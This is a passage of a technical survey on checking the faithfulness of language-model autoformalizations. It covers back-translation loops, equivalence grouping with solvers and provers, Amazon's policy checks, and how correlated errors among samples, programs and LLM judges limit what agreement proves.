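A high rate of agreement is useful only if formalizations that pass are more likely to be faithful. Amrollahi and colleagues first tested this with BART-large, a language-inference model of about 0.4 billion parameters that estimates whether one text follows from another. It compared each source text with its back-translation in both directions. They counted a rule as drifted if the scores put the texts in the category "contradiction" or "unrelated".

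When the same model did the diagnosis, drift was 1.45 to 2.52 times as common among failing rules as among passing ones, depending on the model and the set of rules. The following totals combine the counts for both models and both sets, so almost every rule appears twice.

| | Drift among passing rules | Drift among failing rules | Drift among all rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before repair | 39 of 258 (15.1%) | 47 of 195 (24.1%) | 86 of 453 (19.0%) |
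| After repair | 57 of 378 (15.1%) | 23 of 75 (30.7%) | 80 of 453 (17.7%) |

Agreement therefore carries some information, and did so before any repair. But repair added 120 rules to the passing group and reduced the number with drift by only six. It mostly made the formalizations agree with each other and barely changed how well the back-translations matched the source texts.

One likely reason is that Claude's most common diagnosis was an error in the re-formalization, which accounted for 55% of its diagnoses on traffic rules and 60% on wildlife rules. Repairing the re-formalization doesn't change the first formalization, which is the one the user will keep. If the diagnosis is right, the repair only removes a false alarm.

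Amrollahi and colleagues chose the drift measure's two categories after seeing that only those two clearly separated passing from failing rules, so some of the gap comes from that choice. Under a stricter measure, which counts only rules whose two texts were "equivalent", the gap across all the repair methods is only 4 percentage points (42.4% of passing rules and 38.4% of failing ones).

The measure of drift also excludes one-way implication, which is the pattern a missing condition would produce. For example, "the result is the largest element" implies "the result is at least as large as every element", but the reverse does not hold. The paper labels such cases "strengthened" or "weakened", depending on the direction. Together, these two categories cover 32.4% of passing rules and 25.2% of failing rules, so one-way implication is more common where the loop reports success.

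Most of that difference comes from the label "strengthened", which Amrollahi and colleagues attribute to wordy back-translations that look stricter than the original. But the decision rule in an earlier version of their paper assigns this label when the source text implies the back-translation and not the other way round. Candidate A's back-translation would produce this pattern, while a stricter one would produce the opposite. Unless their code feeds in the texts in reverse order, some of these passing rules may have lost a condition. The language-inference model is too unreliable on legal prose to determine how many did.

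### A blind reading of 25 rules

In the study by Amrollahi and colleagues, an author with formal-methods training also read 25 rules and Claude's formalizations of them, without knowing which had passed the equivalence check.

| Equivalence check | Rules read | Faithful | One detail wrong | Seriously wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Passed | 14 | 13 | 1 | 0 |
| Failed | 11 | 8 | 3 | 0 |

The reader judged 1 of the 14 passing formalizations not faithful, against 3 of the 11 failing ones. This is consistent with the drift rates, but it is very weak evidence. If the check were unrelated to faithfulness, at least three of the four flawed formalizations would fail it about one time in five. The sample contains no serious errors, so it cannot show whether the loop catches them.

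The reader found 8 of the 11 failing formalizations faithful, so a failure in this loop is often a false alarm. The loop makes two more translations after the first, and a mistake in either can cause a disagreement. A user who discarded every failing formalization would lose many faithful ones.

The sample deliberately includes many failing rules, so its raw counts are not error rates. Scaling them to Claude's pass rates on all 227 rules gives a false acceptance rate of about 21% if the sampled verdicts date from before repair, and about 61% if they date from after it. The second figure is higher because repair leaves far fewer rules in the failing group. Both estimates are rough because they depend on the single flawed formalization that passed.

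### Why GPT kept blaming the first formalization

The diagnosing model chooses which text to rewrite, but it does not determine whether two formalizations are equivalent. When GPT-5.2 diagnosed its own disagreements, it attributed the error to the first formalization in 83% of cases for traffic rules and 97% for wildlife rules. Each of these diagnoses meant redoing all three translations. For GPT-5.2, diagnosis therefore took more model calls than starting again, at 26.4 per repaired wildlife rule compared with 11.6.

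The diagnosing model had instructions to start with the first formalization and stop at the first mismatch. Amrollahi and colleagues removed that order and asked GPT to consider all three translations together. For the same initial disagreements, the share attributed to the first formalization fell from 84% to 9% for traffic and from 96% to 16% for wildlife. GPT now attributed most of the disagreements to the re-formalization. The researchers did not rerun the repairs with the new prompt, so it is unclear whether these diagnoses were better.

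In a rerun of the repairs, Claude diagnosed the errors while GPT still did all the translating and repairing. Claude identified the first formalization as the source of the error a little under half the time. Agreement rose from 124 to 136 traffic rules and from 60 to 72 wildlife rules, and the number of calls per repair on wildlife rules fell to 6.1.

Higher agreement does not prove that Claude's diagnoses were correct, because a repair can produce agreement without fixing the original mistake. In the blind reading, the reader chose the same faulty translation as Claude in 7 of the 11 failing cases. Diagnosis requires a model to compare English with formal logic, which is the task the solver was meant to avoid. A mistaken diagnosis can lead the model to rewrite a faithful first formalization, or to keep an unfaithful one and adjust the later texts instead.

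### How the loop accepts candidate A

Suppose the first formalization is candidate A. An accurate back-translation omits the same condition as candidate A, so formalizing it accurately produces candidate A again. The solver proves the two formalizations equivalent and the algorithm reports success in step 2, so the diagnosing model, which would have compared candidate A with the source text, never runs.

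Amrollahi and colleagues acknowledge that the loop can settle on a stable but wrong meaning, and that a condition dropped from the first formalization may be missing from the re-formalization too. They therefore say that an expert should review formalizations that pass before anyone uses them in safety-critical applications. Their loop also handles each rule separately, so if a rule depends on a definition elsewhere in the code, all three translations can ignore that definition and still agree.

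For candidate A, the loop raises an alarm only if a later translation goes wrong. An informalizer might recognise the familiar task and write "returns the largest element". The model would probably formalize this as candidate B, and the solver would find a case where the two candidates differ. In the ordinary back-translation check, the same mistake by the informalizer would hide the error from the judge. An accurate back-translation gives the judge a chance to notice the missing condition but lets the loop finish without an alarm.

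Better back-translation and re-formalization do not make the loop better at finding errors in the first formalization, because if both were perfect, the loop would accept *every* first formalization, faithful or not. The same model writes both formalizations, but the second is easier because the back-translation is already explicit and uses the vocabulary's own terms. The loop probably predicts faithfulness to some extent because complicated rules cause mistakes in all the translations, so a disagreement is a sign that the rule was hard.

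Researchers in machine translation faced a similar problem two decades ago. Somers (2005), in *Round-Trip Translation*, found that translating a text into another language and back poorly predicted both the quality of a translation system and the text's suitability for machine translation. *INVAR-Agri* (2026), a paper on errors in multilingual farm-machinery manuals, recounts an early finding that a bad translation of the idiom "tit for tat" can come back as perfect English. It also cites later work in which round-trip scores matched human ratings well for whole translation systems but only weakly for single sentences. The drift results for Texas law are likewise averages over many rules, but a user has to decide about one formalization at a time.

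If formalizing the back-translation again produces a formalization that matches the original, that is some evidence that the back-translation is complete, because a model could recover the formalization from the English alone. This helps with loose descriptions like those that misled the judge in Liu and colleagues' example of the null element. The evidence isn't conclusive, since a model can read a vague phrase such as "the sum of the first n terms" the same wrong way twice. Still, a match gives someone who cannot read the formalization more reason to trust its back-translation, which they can then compare with the source text.

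The loop tests whether two more translations preserve the meaning of the first formalization. It does not test whether that meaning was right, because the re-formalization does not use the source text. In one of Clover's six checks, Sun and colleagues avoid this problem by having GPT-4 write a new contract directly from the original English description. Dafny then tries to prove the new contract equivalent to the existing one. If the existing contract is candidate A and the new one is candidate B, the proof fails, which reveals the missing condition.

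## Comparing several formalizations of the same text

Clover has GPT-4 write a new contract from the English description, and Dafny can compare it with the existing contract because both are formal. The same idea works with more than two formalizations. A generator that samples its output at random may formalize a source text differently each time, and a solver can compare all the results.

In *Autoformalizing Mathematical Statements by Symbolic Equivalence and Semantic Consistency*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2024) reason that correct formalizations of the same text are logically equivalent even if they use different symbols. Incorrect ones can be wrong in many ways, so they may not be equivalent to each other. They also found that GPT-4 often produced a correct formalization on some attempts but not on others. The share of problems with at least one correct formalization in ten attempts was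 19.5 to 26.5 percentage points higher than the share formalized correctly in one attempt.

One method samples k formalizations of a text, tests pairs for equivalence and groups those that are equivalent. Each formalization's score is the size of its group divided by k, and the user keeps one from the largest group. Ten formalizations make 45 pairs, but the solver can skip many of them, because if X is equivalent to Y and Y to Z, then X is equivalent to Z.

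### Candidates A and B

Suppose a model formalizes "return the largest element" ten times for a list of two numbers. Six attempts have the meaning of candidate B, three match candidate A and one matches candidate C. The six may look quite different from each other. One of them could be

(x₁ ≥ x₂ and m = x₁) or (x₂ > x₁ and m = x₂).

The solver finds no values on which this formula and candidate B disagree, so the two belong in the same group. For candidates A and B, it might return x₁ = 4, x₂ = 4 and m = 5, which A allows and B forbids. Candidate C allows no values, so it forms a group by itself. The scores are 0.6 for B, 0.3 for A and 0.1 for C, so the method selects B.

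If six of the ten attempts had left out the condition that m is in the list, the method would have selected candidate A. It relies on the generator's mistakes being less common or more varied than its correct answers. It still has an advantage over the loop that Amrollahi and colleagues tested, where the re-formalization never uses the source text. Every attempt in this method starts from the source text, so one attempt that includes the missing condition is enough to reveal a disagreement.

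### Why any two true theorems are equivalent

Candidate A is true for some values of the list and the result and false for others. Two contracts are equivalent if they agree on all values, which is a demanding test. But a complete theorem, such as "there are infinitely many primes", has no values left to choose, so it is either true or false.

Two statements are equivalent if each implies the other. A prover that can prove T without assuming S has also proved that S implies T. It can therefore prove any two statements equivalent if it can prove each one separately. For example, if it can prove "there are infinitely many primes" and "the square root of 2 is irrational", it can prove them equivalent to each other and to "4 = 4". It can also prove any two statements equivalent if it can disprove both.

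An ideal prover would sort all formalizations of theorems into at most two groups, true and false, so it would group a faithful formalization of a true theorem with every unfaithful one that is also true. A stronger prover makes this problem worse because it can prove more formalizations without using the assumption that another one holds.

### Comparing assumptions and conclusions separately

Li and colleagues split each statement into its assumptions, P, and its conclusion, Q. They call P₁ → Q₁ and P₂ → Q₂ *symbolically equivalent* if both parts match:

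P₁ ≡ P₂ and Q₁ ≡ Q₂.

For example, "if n is even, then n² is even" and "if n is a multiple of 4, then n² is even" are both true, so they are equivalent as whole statements. But n = 2 satisfies only the first assumption, so the split test separates them. The test can also separate two faithful formalizations, because a model could write the first theorem with no assumptions and put the whole "if … then" sentence in the conclusion.

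The test is meant for statements whose assumptions don't contradict each other. To check this, a prover replaces the conclusion with something false, such as 0 = 1. If it can prove the new statement, the assumptions contradict each other and the original statement was vacuous.

Before comparing two statements, the method also has to work out which variables correspond. For example, GPT-4 formalized "the product of 0.666… and 6 is 4" once with x and y and once with a and b. If each statement has n variables, there are n! ways to pair them, which quickly becomes too many to try.

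When the conclusion is an equation or inequality, Li and colleagues move everything to one side and call the result α. In the example, α = xy − 4 becomes an extra assumption and the conclusion becomes α = 0. The original variables become auxiliary, so the comparison depends only on what the assumptions imply about α, and the variables don't need to be paired. For other conclusions, they pair variables with similar names and try only the best few pairings.

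This use of α brings back part of the original problem. If a true theorem concludes with an equation and its assumptions are consistent, those assumptions force α to be 0, whatever the theorem is about, and α is also 0 for "4 = 4". The test does detect GPT-4's attempt to write 0.666… as 0.66, because α is then −0.04. But Li and colleagues acknowledge that it treats the correct formalization as equivalent to "4 = 4". To tell these apart, they use a small language model, BERT, to score how similar each formalization's back-translation is to the source text.

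In another example, two formalizations share a mistake. The source statement is that 4 raised to the sum of five *positive* integers is divisible by 2. GPT-4 formalized it twice, with different variable names, and left out "positive" both times. Isabelle's natural numbers include 0, so the sum can be 0, and both versions are false because 4⁰ = 1 is odd. Comparing them cannot reveal the omission because they make the same claim.

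### Limiting the methods of proof

Another remedy is to allow only simple proofs of equivalence. In Lean, BEq (Bidirectional Extended Definitional Equivalence) tries to derive each of two statements from the other using a restricted set of proof steps. According to *ITPEval*, the original version first tries a command that searches for a single result to complete the proof, then has a language model propose sequences of permitted steps.

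Poiroux, Weiss and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Autoformalization using Type Checking*, point out that the search command can use other theorems from Lean's library. It might then prove T without using S, which would make unrelated true theorems count as equivalent. To prevent this, they restrict the command to S, so a successful proof shows that T follows from S in one short step.

This restricted test misses many faithful formalizations, so Poiroux and colleagues added two more ways to derive T from S. One matches the conclusions of S and T, then tries to derive the assumptions of S from those of T. The other derives the conclusion of S under the assumptions of T, then tries to reach T from it by simplification. The resulting test, BEq+, uses no language model and runs on an ordinary processor.

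The evaluation used 3,752 human-labelled formalizations, of which 1,142 were correct. Each had a reference formalization. The restricted test identified 30.9% of the correct formalizations, and BEq+ identified 48.3%.

Limiting the proof steps replaces logical equivalence with something closer to "obvious equivalence", where the permitted steps determine what counts as obvious. The original difficulty may remain for very easy theorems, because if simplification alone can prove T, then T still follows from any S.

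### What a failed proof means

Even BEq+ fails to prove more than half of the correct formalizations equivalent to their references. A failed proof may mean that the two statements differ, or only that the search was too limited to prove them equivalent. *ITPEval* used a version of BEq with fixed proof steps on 322 theorem statements that models had translated into Lean from other proof assistants. Lean accepted all 322 as well formed, but the test proved only 174 (54.0%) equivalent to the reference. The other 148 include both statements whose meaning changed and equivalent statements that the search missed, in unknown proportions.

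Some of the missed equivalences in Li and colleagues' paper look trivial to a person. For example, Isabelle has two ways to write a power, with different definitions, and the provers failed to match formalizations that used different ones. In another case, the only visible difference was a pair of spaces around the power symbol, but the spaces changed how Isabelle assigned types to the numbers, and the proof failed.

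Grouping separates two formalizations when a solver finds a case that distinguishes them, but also when a prover runs out of time, which leaves open whether they differ. Suppose that six of ten attempts are faithful and the other four are copies of candidate A, which is not. If the prover fails to show that two ways of writing the faithful version are equivalent, the six may split into two groups of three, and candidate A is selected because its group of four is the largest. *FOL-Proof* (2026), which uses Z3 to compare a model's translation with rule-based ones, avoids this mistake by abstaining when a check is inconclusive.

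A checker for hardware assertions shows how reliable acceptances can be when the checker can abstain. Zou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Reward-Weighted On-Policy Distillation*, built it from open-source tools, including Z3, to help train a model. The checker compares a generated assertion with a reference rather than with other samples. It first tries to prove the generated assertion from the reference, then the reference from the generated assertion. If candidate B were the reference and candidate A the generated assertion, only the first proof would succeed, and the checker would label A as weaker.

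The checker returns no verdict if it times out or if an assertion uses an unsupported operator, such as one requiring that something *eventually* happens. It covers only a limited number of clock cycles, so a verdict of "equivalent" holds only within that limit.

Zou and colleagues compared the open checker's verdicts with those of JasperGold, a commercial verification tool, on 379 assertions from one version of their model. The open checker labelled 144 as equivalent to the reference, and JasperGold confirmed all of them. If JasperGold is right about these, probably less than about 2% of the open checker's acceptances on similar material are wrong.

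For the other 235 assertions, the open checker abstained, found only a one-way implication or rejected the assertion. JasperGold accepted some of these. Judging by its pass rates for the same model, about 300 of the 379 assertions were correct, so the open checker recognised only around half of the correct ones.

### What grouping gained in 2024

Li and colleagues tested grouping on 400 competition problems from MATH and the 488 problems in miniF2F, with ten attempts per problem. They used five models, all from 2024 or earlier. As a baseline, they ranked the attempts by the probability the model assigned to each one. Codex and GPT-4 did not provide these probabilities, so the researchers prompted those models to rank their own attempts.

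The table gives the percentage of problems for which the top-ranked formalization was correct.

| Model | MATH, baseline | MATH, grouping | miniF2F, baseline | miniF2F, grouping |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B | 18.1 | 26.7 | 7.5 | 14.5 |
| Llemma-34B | 33.4 | 41.1 | 21.3 | 32.0 |
| DeepSeek-v2 | 37.3 | 42.4 | 26.8 | 28.4 |
| Codex | 43.8 | 46.1 | 30.0 | 36.5 |
| GPT-4 | 37.5 | 42.0 | 32.9 | 41.1 |

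Grouping helped every model on both sets of problems. The MATH results are better evidence, because people checked those formalizations. On miniF2F, an automatic equivalence test compared each formalization with a reference. Formalizations that a prover can easily match with each other are probably also easier to match with a reference, which would favour grouping. Li and colleagues also found mistakes in the references. One reference assumes that a function f is always positive and concludes that f(n) = n for every n, which is impossible when n is 0.

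Adding the back-translation similarity score raised GPT-4's accuracy to 45.3% on MATH and 43.6% on miniF2F. By itself, it did worse than grouping for every model. The score measures how similar two texts are, but changing one symbol in a mathematical statement can change its meaning while leaving the text almost the same.

The gains varied with difficulty. On the hardest of MATH's five levels, GPT-4's top choice was correct for 24.3% of the 111 problems with or without grouping. Grouping can only select from the formalizations it is given, and a hard problem may have no correct ones or only a few scattered ones.

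Li and colleagues normally used twelve of Isabelle's automatic proof methods and two SMT solvers. When they kept only two basic proof methods, `auto` and `simp`, they found almost as many equivalences, and accuracy barely changed. So most of the equivalences that either setup could find were easy to prove, which is encouraging for anyone who wants a simple comparer. But both setups may have missed the same hard equivalences, so the result does not show that simple provers find most of the equivalences that exist.

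Grouping also exposed a labelling mistake. An expert had marked one GPT-4 formalization as correct but missed another that the provers showed was equivalent. Ranking the attempts with both scores reduced the number a person would have to read to find a correct one by 8.4% to 21.9% compared with the baseline.

### Larger samples and disagreements over meaning

Poiroux and colleagues took larger samples, discarded attempts that Lean rejected as badly formed, and chose among the rest with simpler methods, such as a majority vote. With 50 attempts per problem, this raised GPT-4o's accuracy on undergraduate mathematics from 31.0% to 45.1%. They conclude that the models' samples often include a correct formalization and that the main difficulty is finding it.

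When formalizations of a software requirement disagree, the cause may be ambiguity in the source text. *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026) compares independently sampled formalizations of medical device requirements and uses disagreement among them to expose ambiguity. If a requirement has two reasonable readings, choosing the largest group of matching formalizations hides the ambiguity from the person who could resolve it.

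*Safe Autoformalization* (Acar and Goldweber, 2026) gives the example "All requests to the payment service must be authenticated". One candidate formalization requires both sides to present certificates, and stricter ones also require a signed token or an approved network address. A looser one accepts any valid credential. No two of these are equivalent, so a vote only shows which reading the model produces most often. But the solver can sort them by strength, because some imply others.

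Their system uses this ordering to search for the weakest safe formalization. Candidate B implies candidate A, and the only cases that A allows and B forbids are those in which m is at least as large as every element but is not in the list. A language model decides whether these cases satisfy the source text. They do not, so the search stops at B.

On 20 security requirements that experts reviewed, majority voting over equivalence groups chose an unsafe formalization five times, while Acar and Goldweber's system never did. With only 20 cases, the system's true failure rate could be as high as about 14%. In another 152 cases, Acar and Goldweber inspected only the choices that a language model had flagged, and confirmed that three were too weak.

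They also asked the same language model to judge each candidate as a whole instead of the difference between two candidates. This method was unsafe in five of the 20 cases and rejected every candidate in another six. On this small sample, judging a specific difference was more reliable than judging a complete formalization.

### Amazon's repeated translations

Grouping always selects something, even if all ten attempts are wrong. A checker must be able to reject, so it has to require a minimum level of agreement. Automated Reasoning checks, a service from Amazon Web Services, does this when it tests a chatbot's answers against a company's written policy. *A Neurosymbolic Approach to Natural Language Formalization and Verification*, by An, Bayless and colleagues, describes how it works.

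Language models first turn the policy into logical rules, which experts can review and correct. When the chatbot answers a question, several language models independently translate the question and answer into premises, P, and a conclusion, C, using the variables defined for the policy. For each claim P → C, a solver then calculates a confidence score, the share of translations that imply the claim without contradicting P. The second condition is necessary because a translation that contradicts P would imply P → C whatever C is.

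In one example, a senior with $35.40 wants to visit a park in the low season, and the chatbot answers that this isn't enough. If all three models translate the answer the same way, the confidence score is 3/3. If one model translates it as "the visitor can enter", the two claims score 2/3 and 1/3. The service requires full agreement by default. If the score is too low, it reports the translation as ambiguous and returns two conflicting translations with a case on which they differ. Otherwise, the solver checks whether the conclusion follows from the policy.

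Comparing translations directly is stricter than comparing the verdicts a solver reaches from them. An and colleagues note that an earlier system, LINC, takes a majority vote over a solver's verdicts. *Beyond Solver Verdicts* (2026) points out that two translations can produce the same verdict without being equivalent, so a vote on verdicts cannot distinguish them.

An and colleagues tested the service on 1,131 valid answers and 558 answers that did not follow from the policy.

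| Translations required to agree | Valid answers approved | Other answers wrongly approved | Wrong share of all approvals |
|---|---|---|---|
| No repeated translation | 317 (28.0%) | 27 (4.8%) | 7.8% |
| Two of three | 191 (16.9%) | 14 (2.5%) | 6.8% |
| Three of three | 169 (14.9%) | 10 (1.8%) | 5.6% |

Requiring all three translations to agree removed 17 of the 27 wrong approvals, but it also removed almost half of the correct ones, so the share of approvals that were wrong fell only from 7.8% to 5.6%. For comparison, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acting as a judge approved 35.4% of the valid answers, and 8.0% of its approvals were wrong.

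An and colleagues emphasise that the service achieves more than 99% "soundness", which they define as one minus the share of all decisions, including rejections, that are wrong approvals. A system that never approved anything would score 100% by this measure. Someone relying on an approval needs the 5.6% figure instead.

These errors come from the whole system, so they don't give a false acceptance rate for the translations alone. A mistake in the policy's rules would affect the final check even if all three translations were perfect. The ten remaining errors may therefore come from faulty rules as well as from misreadings that all three models shared.

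### The solver never reads the source text

The solver in Amazon's service compares formulas with one another, as do the provers that Li and colleagues used. Ten copies of candidate A would therefore receive a perfect score of 1.0 whether the source text asked for the largest element or for any number at least as large as every element.

The comparer can be much weaker than the generator. It doesn't need to understand English, and on Li and colleagues' problems, two basic proof methods did nearly as well as a much larger set. A person can also audit its proof that six formalizations agree. But all six are the generator's readings of the source text, and the proof doesn't compare them with that text.

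## Errors that samples and checks share

Some texts are harder than others, so a mistake in one sample of a text usually makes a mistake in the next more likely. For a generator that misreads one text in ten, multiplying the probabilities therefore usually underestimates how often five samples of the same text will all be wrong. It gives a rate of once in 100,000 times, which would be correct if the mistakes were independent.

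Software engineers ran into this problem with N-version programming, in which several people write the same program separately and the system uses the majority's output. *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* (Eckhardt and Lee, 1985) models how often such programs fail together. In the model, each input x has its own probability of failure, t(x). A later paper, *The Effect of Testing on Reliability of Fault-Tolerant Software*, calls this probability the input's "difficulty". For formalizations, x is a source text and t(x) is the probability that a sample misreads it.

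### Why separate samples fail together

Two samples of the same text are separate draws, so both misread it with probability t(x)². Averaged over all texts, the probability that both are wrong is

(mean of t)² + variance of t.

Let t be the probability that a version fails on a given text. If failures were independent, two versions would both fail on a randomly chosen text with probability (mean of t)². The actual probability is higher by the variance of t. Eckhardt and Lee prove that failures are independent exactly when this variance is zero, meaning every text is equally hard, so producing the versions separately does not by itself make their failures independent.

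Suppose the probability that a generator misreads a text is 0.8 for 10% of texts and 0.02 for the rest. A single sample is then wrong 9.8% of the time, averaged over all texts.

| | If errors were independent | With hard and easy texts |
|---|---|---|
| Two samples both wrong | 1.0% | 6.4% |
| Five samples all wrong | 0.001% | 3.3% |
| At least three of five wrong | 0.8% | 9.4% |

A majority vote among five samples barely improves on a single sample. Three samples would do slightly better, with an error rate of 9.1%. With very many samples the rate approaches 10%, because the majority is then wrong on every hard text. Requiring all five to agree helps more. Even if wrong samples always agreed, only 3.9% of the unanimous results would be wrong. If the samples' errors were independent, that figure would be about 0.0015%.

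### Wrong in the same way

Two samples can both be wrong without agreeing. In the 0.666… problem from Li and colleagues, two of GPT-4's four samples cut the decimal short, but one wrote 0.66 and the other 0.6666, so they would not count as agreeing. In the example above, if each hard text had two equally likely misreadings instead of one, all five samples would share a misreading for 0.2% of texts instead of 3.3%.

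A missing condition is more dangerous than a wrong number because samples are more likely to share it. Samples can get a number wrong in many different ways, but two samples that omit the same condition and are otherwise correct are equivalent.

Ambiguous wording can also lead samples from one model to make the same mistake, since they share all their training. *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026) points out that programmers with the same training or reference materials tend to misread an unclear specification in the same way.

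A misleading library definition can have the same effect. *Beyond Compilation* (Zhang, Gallardo Candela and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a textbook exercise in which a non-empty set of real matrices "closed under products and inverses" must contain the identity matrix. The Lean version copied those conditions directly. But Lean's mathematics library, Mathlib, defines the inverse of a matrix that has no inverse as the zero matrix, so the set containing only the zero matrix meets every condition without containing the identity. Any sample that translates the English phrase word for word will make this mistake.

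Unstated conventions cause similar trouble. *ProofPatch* (2026), a paper on reviewing Lean statements, describes two formalizations of an exercise from a textbook by Ireland and Rosen. Both let n be any natural number, which in Lean includes 0, and are false when n is 0. The benchmark labeled them faithful.

### Twenty-seven programs from one specification

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) reports the best-known test of independence. Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from the same specification, without discussing the work with each other. Each program had to decide from simulated radar data whether to launch an interceptor against a missile. Each first had to pass its own set of 200 random tests; the sets differed so that they would not filter out the same faults from every program.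 The researchers then ran all 27 programs on a million random cases and compared the results with those of a program that had already gone through several million tests.

The programs were very reliable individually. Six never failed, and the worst failed in just under 1% of cases. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, while their individual failure rates predict about 126 if failures were independent. Eight programs failed together in two of those cases.

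About half of the faults involved more than one program. Four programmers compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which gives wrong answers in borderline cases when the arithmetic has limited precision. More than one programmer forgot that three points also lie on a straight line when the angle between them is 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson thought that none of the shared faults came from ambiguity in the specification. They suggested that some parts of the problem were harder, or that compilers and tests had removed the more individual mistakes and left the common ones. If the second explanation is right, rejecting every formalization that doesn't compile could make the remaining errors more alike.

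Algirdas Avizienis, who helped invent N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the Knight and Leveson experiment for its casual programming process, inadequate testing and small size. They claimed that their own experiments were more disciplined and had produced few identical faults. In one, which used six programming languages, they found only one identical pair among the 82 faults removed before acceptance. In *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, Knight and Leveson answered that their critics had not tested for independence in that experiment, and that different faults can still make programs fail on the same input. The independence hypothesis was also rejected in a NASA experiment with 20 programs, in which one of the critics had taken part.

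Another objection, from the former student Mark Joseph, matters more for formalizations. He argued that a majority vote gives a wrong result only when the failing programs produce similar errors. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which produces no result has also failed. That is true for an interceptor, but a checker of formalizations can reject samples that disagree, so disagreement between wrong samples is useful to it. Knight and Leveson's experiment counted joint failures whether or not the wrong outputs matched, so it doesn't show how often samples would agree on something false.

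They also did not claim that voting is useless. The average program failed in 0.07% of cases and the average group of three in 0.004%, a large improvement, although independent failures would have brought the group figure down to about 0.0001%.

### How often language models make the same mistake

In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions on Stanford's HELM leaderboard. When two models were both wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with 33% if they had picked wrong answers at random. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42.3%, compared with 12.7% at random.

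In one study, more accurate models agreed more often in their errors, even when different companies had built them. Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, found the same trend with a measure that corrects for the agreement expected from the models' accuracy. Part of the trend may come from errors in the answer keys, since good models that all give the right answer to a wrongly marked question appear to share a mistake. Both studies predate the current generation of models.

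Studies from 2026 still find many shared errors. In *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?*, when models answered a legal question incorrectly, they picked the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, though at least one model was right on 98.4% of the questions. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* reports an average correlation of 0.77 between the errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 forecasting questions. Earlier work on human forecasters typically found correlations of 0.1 to 0.3.

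One way to express this is the number of independent judges that a panel is worth. For k judges whose errors have an average correlation ρ, it is

k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ).

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) found a correlation of 0.391 among nine models on a labelling task, which makes the panel equivalent to 2.18 independent judges. Adding more judges with the same correlation could never raise that number above 2.6. All nine models were wrong on 51 items, but if they were independent, the expected number would be less than one. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), ten open-weight models judging responses were equivalent to 3.51 independent judges.

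These rates don't carry over directly to formalization. A multiple-choice question has only a few wrong answers, so two models can easily pick the same one, but a text can be formalized wrongly in many more ways. Work on generated code has a similar gap. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) points out that measuring whether programs are correct or written differently does not show whether they fail on the same inputs.

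Results from Zhang and colleagues show that failures cluster on particular texts. They ran a GPT-5.2 agent on 227 university-level statements with eight different sets of tools, and 19.8% to 58.1% of the formalizations passed their test for faithfulness. If the failures had been independent, about two statements would have failed under all eight sets, but 52 did. Some of those failures were formalizations that didn't compile, and some of the textbook statements were themselves defective, so 52 is not a count of shared misreadings.

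### When the judge shares the misreading

A second model used as a check can share the generator's errors, just as a second sample can. In another case from Zhang and colleagues, a formalization expressed the sum of a series with Mathlib's `HasSum`. For real numbers, `HasSum` implies that the series converges absolutely, which the source text did not assume. Two models acting as judges and two of three human reviewers accepted the formalization, but a later check in Lean exposed the error.

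Back-translation could easily miss it too, because an informalizer that makes the same mistake about `HasSum` would write "the series converges". Formalizing that sentence would probably produce `HasSum` again.

Shared difficulty also affects how well a benchmark predicts a judge's performance. Suppose a judge checking the generator from the earlier example accepts 60% of unfaithful formalizations of hard texts but 10% of those of easy texts. If researchers plant errors in randomly chosen texts, they measure a false acceptance rate of 15%. But 82% of the generator's own errors are on the hard texts, so the judge accepts 51% of those errors. Planted errors, like most of those in claimcheck's benchmark, can therefore make a check look much safer than it is.

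There is evidence that judges favour models that resemble them. Goel and colleagues had nine models judge 39 others' answers to questions from MMLU-Pro, a hard general-knowledge benchmark, without the answer key. Every judge gave higher scores to models whose mistakes were more like its own, even after the researchers controlled for accuracy. For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of its smaller relative Qwen2.5-7B's answers as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which was more accurate. Kim and colleagues found that a judge overrates weaker models, especially those from its own provider, because it marks a wrong answer as correct when it would have given the same one.

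### Two judges in place of human review

Zhang and colleagues tested whether two judge models from different families could stand in for human reviewers. Their automatic test accepted a formalization if it compiled and both GPT-5.2 and Gemini-2.5-Pro gave it at least 9 out of 10 for faithfulness. Three people then reviewed 59 outputs from Aristotle, a system from the company Harmonic, without seeing the judges' scores. The test's result matched the human majority on 54 of them (91.5%), and 44 of the 46 formalizations it accepted were faithful (95.7%).

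Those figures are a poor measure of how many errors the judges missed, because Aristotle made few. Of the 59 outputs, 53 compiled and 47 of these were faithful, so accepting everything that compiled would have been right 88.7% of the time. The judges accepted two of the six unfaithful outputs that compiled. If the `HasSum` formalization, which the human majority had passed, also counts as unfaithful, they accepted three of seven.

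The researchers' own agent made more errors and so gives a better estimate of the judges' error rates. The judges rejected 67 of its compiling formalizations, and reviewers confirmed that 54 of those were unfaithful. An expert's sample suggests that about six of the 131 they accepted were also unfaithful. The false acceptance and false rejection rates are therefore both roughly 9%.

Gemini added very little as a second judge. Across all the systems tested, it accepted 1,309 of the 1,326 formalizations that GPT-5.2 had accepted. Most of those formalizations were faithful, so two good judges would often agree on them, and the overlap alone doesn't prove that the judges share errors. Stronger evidence comes from the expert's sample, which contained 72 formalizations that GPT-5.2 had accepted, including three unfaithful ones. Gemini accepted all three and rejected two that were faithful. Zhang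 and colleagues warn against treating the judges' agreement as independent confirmation.

The two judges together still compare well with another human reviewer. When two of the three people reviewing Aristotle's output agreed, the pair's verdict matched theirs 92.7% to 96.0% of the time, and the third reviewer's matched 80.0% to 97.6% of the time. The pair may therefore be a reasonable substitute for one more reviewer, but agreement between the two judges should count as little more than one opinion.

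### What could make the errors less alike

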